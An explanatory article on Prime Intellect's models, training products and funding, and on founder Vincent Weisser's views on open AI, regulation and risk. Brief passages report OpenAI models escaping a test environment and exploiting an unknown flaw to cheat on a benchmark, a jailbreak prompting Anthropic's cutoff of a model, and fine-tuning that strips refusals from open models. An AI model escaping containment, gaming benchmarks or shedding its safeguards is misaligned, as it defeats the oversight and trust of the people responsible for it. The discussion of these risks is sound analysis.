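Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, in a single cluster, using 512 GPUs in 64 servers. That was more than four times as many GPUs as INTELLECT-1 used at once. The cluster had the fast cables that the company had tried to do without in its first two projects. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) note in *INTELLECT-3* that their software could also run across several clusters, but they did not use it that way for this model.

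The model has 106 billion weights and uses about 12 billion of them for each word fragment. The company again started from someone else's base model, this one made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Over two months, it trained the model first on existing worked answers, many written by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and then with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, 44 servers generated attempts and 16 updated the weights. The servers generating attempts received new weights partway through an attempt and continued from there, which cut the time for each round by more than half.

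Z.ai had released its own finished version of the same base model, GLM-4.5-Air, which allows a fairer comparison than the one for INTELLECT-1. INTELLECT-3 beat it on all six tests in the report, scoring 88.0% to 82.0% on the 2025 math competition and 69.3% to 61.5% on a programming test. DeepSeek's larger V3.2 model beat INTELLECT-3 on four of the six. Prime Intellect ran most of these tests itself but published the code so others can check the results. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and how much from training on DeepSeek-R1's answers, though scores were still rising when the run stopped.

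By this measure INTELLECT-3 was Prime Intellect's most successful model, though its training was not distributed in the original sense. The company had shown that it could train a model across continents, but it used one cluster when it wanted the best model it could make. The reinforcement learning software carried over from INTELLECT-2.

### Selling the training tools

That software became the basis of a business. An RL environment contains a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them and a rule for scoring the attempts. Developers had usually built environments into their own training code, which made them hard to share. Prime Intellect's Environments Hub is a public library where anyone can publish an environment as a separate package. By late 2025 it had more than 500, on subjects from proving theorems to tax, and the company paid some contributors bounties. Outsiders could still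 help build the models, but they now contributed tasks more than computing power.

Lab, which opened to all customers in May 2026, is the paid version. The customer supplies a model, tasks and a way to score the results, and Prime Intellect runs the training. According to Sacra, hundreds of researchers and companies had used Lab for more than 10,000 training jobs by the time it opened to everyone.

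The company's favourite example is Ramp, a financial software company that wanted an AI assistant to find answers in spreadsheets. Ramp turned this work into training tasks and used Lab to train FastAsk, a model with 35 billion weights. Sacra reports that FastAsk was 4% more accurate and 27% faster than Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's larger models. Prime Intellect's *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* also gives the 27% figure, but its wording suggests a comparison with Haiku, Anthropic's small, fast model, which would be much harder to beat on speed. Both versions rest on the two companies' own tests, and Ramp's co-chief executive, Karim Atiyeh, who praises FastAsk in the post, is also an investor in Prime Intellect.

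Still, a small model trained for one task can plausibly beat a large general one at it. It is less clear how long the advantage lasts. Sacra warns that customers may stop training their own models if general ones become cheap and good enough. OpenAI is closing its self-service training platform to new jobs in January 2027, which could send customers to Prime Intellect or could be a sign that demand is weak.

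### Money, Prime Agent and Moondream

Prime Intellect's investors changed along with its business. Two cryptocurrency funds, Distributed Global and CoinFund, led the $5.5 million seed round in April 2024. Founders Fund, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $15 million round in February 2025. ChainCatcher's *Decentralized AI protocol Prime Intellect completes $15 million financing* lists Menlo Ventures among the participants, so this is probably the 2025 investment that Menlo calls a "Series A". Radical Ventures led the $130 million round in July 2026, and Axios (2026) reported the $1 billion valuation. Nvidia, Intel and Dell invested through their venture arms. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-3 on Nvidia GPUs, so one of its main suppliers is now a part-owner.

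In July 2026 Prime Intellect said it had more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualised revenue, a level it had reached in under a year. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year, so the company may not yet have taken in $100 million in any 12-month period. The figure also includes GPU rentals, and a marketplace has to pass much of that money on to the owners of the machines. The company has given no profit figure.

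In August 2026 Prime Intellect released Prime Agent, free software that lets a language model run code, use tools and delegate work to other agents. By October people had downloaded it more than 300,000 times, according to *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026). The paper describes using Prime Agent to rewrite its own code in Rust, which took more than 2,000 agents two weeks. The agents ran on GLM-5.3, not on an INTELLECT model, which fits a company that now earns its money by helping people use and adapt open models, whoever made them.

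That month, Palazzolo reported Prime Intellect's purchase of Moondream, a Seattle startup that makes AI for interpreting images. Bishop (2026) reported in *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream, a vision AI startup founded in Seattle* that Prime Intellect wanted the startup mainly for its technology for running models faster. Moondream's founders, Jay Allen and Vik Korrapati, had both worked at Amazon's cloud division and were to lead Prime Intellect's work on inference, the running of finished models. Palazzolo described a crowded market in which companies that run open models for others were looking for ways to stand out, and speed is an obvious one.

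### What happened to collective ownership

The ownership protocol was the part of the plan closest to Weisser's earlier work. VitaDAO let token holders control research they had paid for, and Prime Intellect would let contributors own and govern AI models. A 2024 Prime Intellect press release placed the protocol "at the core of the company's platform". CoinFund expected computing power to become a tradable token first and collective ownership to follow over time. The pitch still included rewards and ownership for contributors when the podcast The Index (2025) interviewed Weisser that May.

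INTELLECT-2 came closest to putting the idea of shared ownership into practice. Its test network used a shared ledger to record who owned each training run and which machines had contributed. Dividing up ownership would require such a record, but the record alone does not give contributors a share. The servers coordinating the machines were also still centrally controlled, although the team planned to change this.

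By July 2026 the company had stopped mentioning the protocol when it described itself, and its funding announcement omits it without explanation. Sacra still lists shared ownership as a way for the company to grow, so the company may not have abandoned it, but there is no sign that contributors ever received a stake in an INTELLECT model.

The models are free to download, so a share in them is worth little unless the owners can charge for their use. The 2024 plan mentioned "programmable licenses" as a source of income, but charging would have made the models less open. The company also needed contributors less once it had paying customers and could assemble a large cluster itself.

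Prime Intellect explains its new direction by pointing to reinforcement learning. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, had left the most advanced AI in the hands of a few laboratories. With reinforcement learning, a company can take a published model and improve it for its own work at far lower cost. This is a good argument for selling training tools, and INTELLECT-3 supports it, but it depends on someone else continuing to pay for pre-training and give away the results, as Z.ai did. The new direction also changes what "ownership" means. The plan in 2024 was for the people who helped build a model to own it, whereas the owners in 2026 are the customers who pay to train one.

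## His views on AI risk and open models

Weisser's reason for building open models is political. He thinks the greatest danger from AI is that a few governments and corporations will control it. He explained this most fully in February 2025, when he and Hagemann spoke to Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution. He didn't present it as a formal argument, but what he said amounts to one:

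1. AI far more capable than people is coming soon.
2. If only a few institutions have it, they will gain lasting power over everyone else, even if the AI does exactly what its owners want.
3. If many people and organisations have it, they can keep one another in check.
4. Everyone should therefore be able to build AI as well as use it, which takes computing power and training tools as well as published weights.

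Weisser said the biggest risk was "full centralization of superintelligence by a few nation states and big tech giants", which he said would disenfranchise much of humanity. He thought the internet had already been centralized under the large platform companies. He has a commercial interest in this view, because Prime Intellect sells the computing power and training tools that a decentralized alternative would need.

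An event in June 2026 supports his worry about control. Anthropic shut off access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models within days of their release, after the US government put export controls on them. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, reports that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Whether or not the decision was justified, it showed that one government and one company could take a leading model away from its users.

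### What he expects, and when

In the interview, Weisser expected superintelligence in "probably the next decade", or by about 2035. He found the shorter timelines given by leaders of the big AI labs very plausible and thought that "most people are not optimistic enough". Kurzweil and Bostrom had first persuaded him, and he was surprised by how well their predictions held up.

He was more cautious about how quickly people could put such systems to use. He expected many applications to develop as driverless cars had, with fast early progress and then a long struggle for reliability. For example, an AI that manages investments is no good if it loses all of a customer's money one time in a hundred. He also drew on the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea that some processes can only be worked out step by step. On this view, curing every disease is harder than writing software because a computer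 can't simulate everything in a body.

He expected people to keep working after AI had made them better off, as most billionaires do even though they could retire. He recommended Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), about what people would live for if technology had solved their practical problems. Labenz asked what a philanthropist would still do if an AI could choose better grants. Weisser replied that anyone who really cared about malaria should be glad to hand the work over. He thought people would still set the goals, and humanity would "hopefully" stay in charge of its huge workforce of AIs.

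### Misalignment

Labenz noticed that "hopefully" and asked for Weisser's p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Weisser declined to give one and called p(doom) "a really dangerous concept", saying that people copy their numbers from one another, cannot explain them and then base policy on them.

This is a fair criticism of false precision, but Labenz did not need a precise number. His own answer is usually 5% to 95%, because nobody has convinced him either that AI will stay under control or that it won't. He asked whether that worry was misplaced. Weisser compared AI to the industrial revolution and the internet, which he said caused upheaval but did far more good than harm. He added that a world government set up to prevent extinction would probably be more dangerous than the "sci fi scenarios" themselves. Neither reply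 quite answers the question, because steam engines could not pursue goals of their own, and the dangers of a world government do not make the risk from AI small.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, faced a similar question on the podcast Clearer Thinking. The host asked why a very intelligent system couldn't simply obey its owner, like a genie in a lamp. Aguirre began with the example of a person who operates a thousand times faster than everyone else. He said nobody could supervise that person closely, even if the person wanted to help.

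Weisser supports research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He said of funding for it that "there should be more of that". He thought AI systems that do research under human oversight were the only realistic way to solve the problem. He also liked models that write out their reasoning, because people can read it and add safety checks, though he admitted that these models sometimes switch into Chinese or produce fragments nobody understands.

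People can fear both misalignment and concentrated power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Luisa Rodriguez that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". If a few companies each run a million copies of their best models, about ten artificial minds could decide almost everything, and nobody yet knows how to give them the right values. Weisser addresses the danger from the companies that own the models much more fully than the danger from the models themselves.

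### Regulation and the large laboratories

Weisser's strongest language in the interview was about regulation. He called the EU AI Act one of the worst ideas for Europe and said it had improved nothing and hurt small startups. Most of the Act's obligations had not yet taken effect, however, so it was too early to judge its results. He also said that Europe's AI community was now "nonexistent" and that he and Hagemann had both left. Europe did have AI companies, including Mistral in Paris and Hagemann's former employer, Aleph Alpha. Weisser said that some major funders of AI policy work privately regretted it, but he did not name them.

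He also opposed compute governance, in which governments oversee AI by monitoring or restricting the chips used for training. He quoted the physicist David Deutsch, who had compared this to regulating code or math. When China banned Bitcoin mining, much of it moved to the United States, and Weisser expected AI computing to move to places such as Malaysia and Singapore in the same way. He thought distributed training made compute rules pointless, because a group could train a model on machines in many countries.

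Prime Intellect's later work has weakened this last point. The company trained its best model, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster, and frontier models need far more chips than it has ever used. Authorities can still find a large data centre. Distributed training may make small projects hard to police, but compute rules are mainly meant to catch large ones.

Labenz asked what society could reasonably expect of the leading laboratories. He thought the final version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had been fairly light, since it mainly required laboratories to publish a safety plan and accept some scrutiny. Weisser had already called the bill a mistake. He said the laboratories were taking "very reasonable" steps, such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Earlier in the conversation he had said, without giving details, that he knew "extremely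 worrying" stories about almost all the laboratories and that they had co-opted people who worked on safety.

But Weisser thought closed models should face stricter regulation than open ones, because outsiders can't inspect them, and that their developers should let independent testers see more than the public product. That is a bigger demand than the one Labenz was defending, and it fits poorly with Weisser's claim that only the well-intentioned obey regulation.

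### From 2025 to 2026

Weisser's position seems to have changed little after the interview. In May 2025, The Index's *Building & Training Open AI Intelligence* summarised his aim as making superintelligence a public good rather than a private monopoly. He also signed The ATOM Project, an appeal for American open models, as did Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. A post on concentrated power that circulated under Weisser's name in June 2026 quotes Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing website Hugging Face, so its wording is not good evidence of Weisser's own views.

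The company's language has changed more. Prime Intellect's *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025) describes its work as "making it possible for anyone to build frontier AI". In the July 2026 funding announcement, the company wrote that "companies can now own their model optimization loop". If a few thousand companies had their own models, power would still be spread more widely than among a handful of laboratories, but it would fall well short of reaching the "everyone" in Weisser's argument.

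In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading AI developers to slow down so that oversight could catch up. Downes (2026) summarises his reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Amodei feared that a more capable swarm of AIs could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Downes doubted that Amodei's proposals matched the danger. Others suspected commercial motives, and Albergotti (2026) argued this in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*.

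Weisser does not appear to have replied publicly to Amodei. His 2025 comments suggest he would welcome outside inspection of the closed laboratories but would oppose any limit on who may train a model.

### Would many systems balance one another?

Labenz found the idea of balance appealing. He said that many drugs are harmless in leaf form but dangerous once purified, and that power might work the same way. But he said, "I really struggle to envision a stable equilibrium." Buterin was unsure about the same question when Weisser interviewed him in 2023.

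AI systems can check one another only if they are roughly equal in strength. Open weights do not ensure this, because a company that can run a million copies of a model has far more power than a person who can run one. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that open source alone will struggle to democratise AI, since few organisations can afford the computing power, further training and oversight that a model needs. It calls for public institutions to provide these.

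Weisser would agree that weights are not enough, which is why he wants computing power and training tools to be widely available too. But he relies mainly on a market to supply them, and although lower prices help small users, richer buyers still have an advantage. He told Labenz that when Nvidia's H100 chips were scarce, the largest AI companies got them first because they paid more.

The systems also need to differ from one another. If millions of people download the same few models, they all get the same hidden faults, and Kokotajlo's ten minds could just as well be ten open models. Prime Intellect adapted both INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 from Chinese companies' models. The technologist Ramez Naam, who shares Weisser's fear of concentrated power, wants researchers to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) also says that competition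 between several closed developers is already much safer than a single laboratory, and that open weights add to that safety. If he is right, some of the benefit of having many systems does not depend on open release.

Rivals may also race, and a developer who fears falling behind has a reason to test less. Prime Intellect describes itself as "racing the most well-funded closed labs in the world". Weisser's plan would create many serious new competitors, and each one would make an agreement to slow down harder to reach.

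Some researchers think such an agreement is already out of reach. The AI safety researcher known as davidad once planned for a world that would coordinate to use AI safely, but has given up hope of that. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that davidad expects both rogue AI and large numbers of aligned AIs. This is close to Weisser's view, but davidad assumes rogue systems will exist and is funding mathematical tools to help the aligned ones deal with them.

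The philosopher Will MacAskill prefers an option between a monopoly and universal access. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence together than for any single actor to build it. Weisser has a good case against a monopoly, but he has not shown that giving everyone the means to build superintelligence would be safer than such a coalition, or than a few competing laboratories under outside inspection.

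### Attackers and defenders

Weisser accepts that some people will misuse AI, but he expects them to be a tiny minority. He thinks the law should focus on stopping them, as it does with cars and the internet. He has also argued that people cannot defend themselves against someone else's powerful AI unless they have one of their own. His approach follows what Buterin calls d/acc, or defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones.

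The size of the minority matters less than how much damage each member can do, because a million careful users do not offset one who releases a dangerous virus. The argument therefore depends on whether defenders gain more from open models than attackers do, which may vary by field.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives a sense of what computer security defenders may face. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and exploited a previously unknown software flaw to cheat on a benchmark. They were not acting for an attacker, so the incident does not settle whether publishing weights helps attackers more than defenders.

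Weisser's allies emphasise the benefit to defenders. In July 2026, companies including Dell, IBM and CrowdStrike signed an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argued that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need similarly capable models, according to Forkast's *25 tech giants defend open weight AI*. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that many signatories would profit if open AI spread.

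The argument works well for organisations that can test their own systems and fix what they find. It is weaker for a small hospital or town council with no security staff, which gains little from being able to download a model but still faces attackers who have downloaded one.

Biology is a harder case for Weisser's view, because people can't protect themselves from a new virus by installing an update. He told Labenz that another pandemic would not be a problem if vaccines, early detection and other defences were in place. METAGENE-1 contributes to those defences. But they have to come first, so his argument supports releasing protective tools now and delaying any general model that could help someone make a virus.

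### Safeguards after release

The strongest objection to publishing the most capable models is that their developers can't take them back. Axios identifies Amodei as the industry's clearest public sceptic of such releases. If the developer of a closed model discovers a dangerous flaw, it can fix the model, ban a user or shut the service down. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the dangerous one. Weisser fears the power to cut off a model overnight, but that power also let Anthropic respond to the Fable 5 jailbreak.

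The safeguards inside an open model are also easy to weaken. Training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, so someone who has the weights can weaken those refusals by training it further on examples in which it complies. In the interview *Michael Nielsen*, the scientist recalls that the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues removed some refusals from one of Meta's early LLaMA models this way and found that it then gave substantially more help. The training tools that Weisser wants everyone to have would also make such retraining easier.

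Labenz also raised the problem that an open model can become more capable after its release. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several mid-sized open models on answers from its reasoning model, R1, and they became far better at reasoning than their original developers would probably have predicted. INTELLECT-3, built on Z.ai's base model, is a later example. A safety test at release can't cover capabilities that other people add later. Labenz thought the world had so far been safe mainly because the available models were "just not that powerful".

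Weisser replied that open systems become safer because so many people attack and repair them, as with blockchains and the software that runs the internet. The comparison is only partly right, because the owner of a web server wants security holes fixed and installs the repairs, whereas the person in control of an open model may want it to be dangerous. Having the weights also doesn't reveal everything about a model. Labenz, who had a small investment in a company that studies the inner workings of models, said that nobody could yet examine one and confirm that it was under control.

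Developers might be able to leave the dangerous knowledge out of a model. METAGENE-1 handles at most 512 fragments of genetic sequence at a time, far too few to write a whole genome, and Labenz praised this as a limit built into the model. He wondered whether a general model could keep its virology in a separate part that developers could remove before release. Many large models already consist of parts called experts, only a few of which are used for any one word. Hagemann doubted that this would work. He said the experts are not specialized by subject, and forcing them to be would probably produce a worse model.

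The founders therefore had a good answer for narrow scientific models but not for general ones. Weisser planned to build an AI scientist that worked under human supervision and to release it in small steps. That supervision works while Prime Intellect runs the system, but anyone who downloaded the weights could run it without supervision.

Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This clear condition would justify holding back a particular model without giving up on open models in general. Weisser named no such condition in the interview.
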